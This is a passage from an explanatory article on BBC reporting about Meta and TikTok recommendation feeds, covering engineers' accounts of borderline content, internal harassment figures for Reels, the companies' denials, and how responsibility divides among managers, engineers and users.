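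An engineer whom the BBC calls Tim worked on reducing borderline content at Meta. He said that Meta was losing ground to TikTok and therefore stopped limiting borderline posts that users were engaging with. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president. If his account is right, managers allowed more of this content after the company had learned to limit it, which is hard to describe as an unforeseen side effect.

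Motyl also said that safety staff who wanted changes to Reels, Instagram's short videos, needed the agreement of the teams in charge of it, who had a reason to refuse because toxic content gets more engagement. According to an internal paper, comments on Reels had a 75 per cent higher prevalence of bullying and harassment than comments on the main Instagram feed, 19 per cent more hate speech and 7 per cent more violence and incitement. These figures may also reflect differences between the people who use Reels and the main feed, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking.

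Meta told the BBC that any suggestion that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for money is wrong, and pointed to its investment in safety. TikTok called the allegations about it "fabricated claims". Critics of the companies selected the documents, which can't show everything managers considered. The documents are still good evidence that Meta's researchers understood the problem, because those researchers reported it themselves in several studies over several years.

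Ding, by contrast, said that TikTok's engineers had "no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself" and relied on other teams to remove harmful posts. He compared this to a car company in which one team builds the engine and another builds the brakes. As his team tried to improve the recommendations almost every week, he began to see more borderline posts after people had been browsing for a while. An engineer in his position might not foresee which posts the system would promote, but could notice this pattern and ask whether the other teams were still able to remove enough of the harmful ones.

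An engineer who handled posts as ID numbers and had no evidence of their effects can reasonably say in defence that nobody programmed the feed to favour provocation. That defence is weaker for a manager who had read the studies, could change a weight, and chose to leave it. Posters who write insults and users who reward them share the responsibility, but neither group can change the ranking for everyone. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring company Facebook bought in 2016, told the BBC that executives answered criticism by saying they weren't responsible for all of society's polarisation. He replied that nobody had said they were, only that they contributed to it and could contribute less with a few changes.
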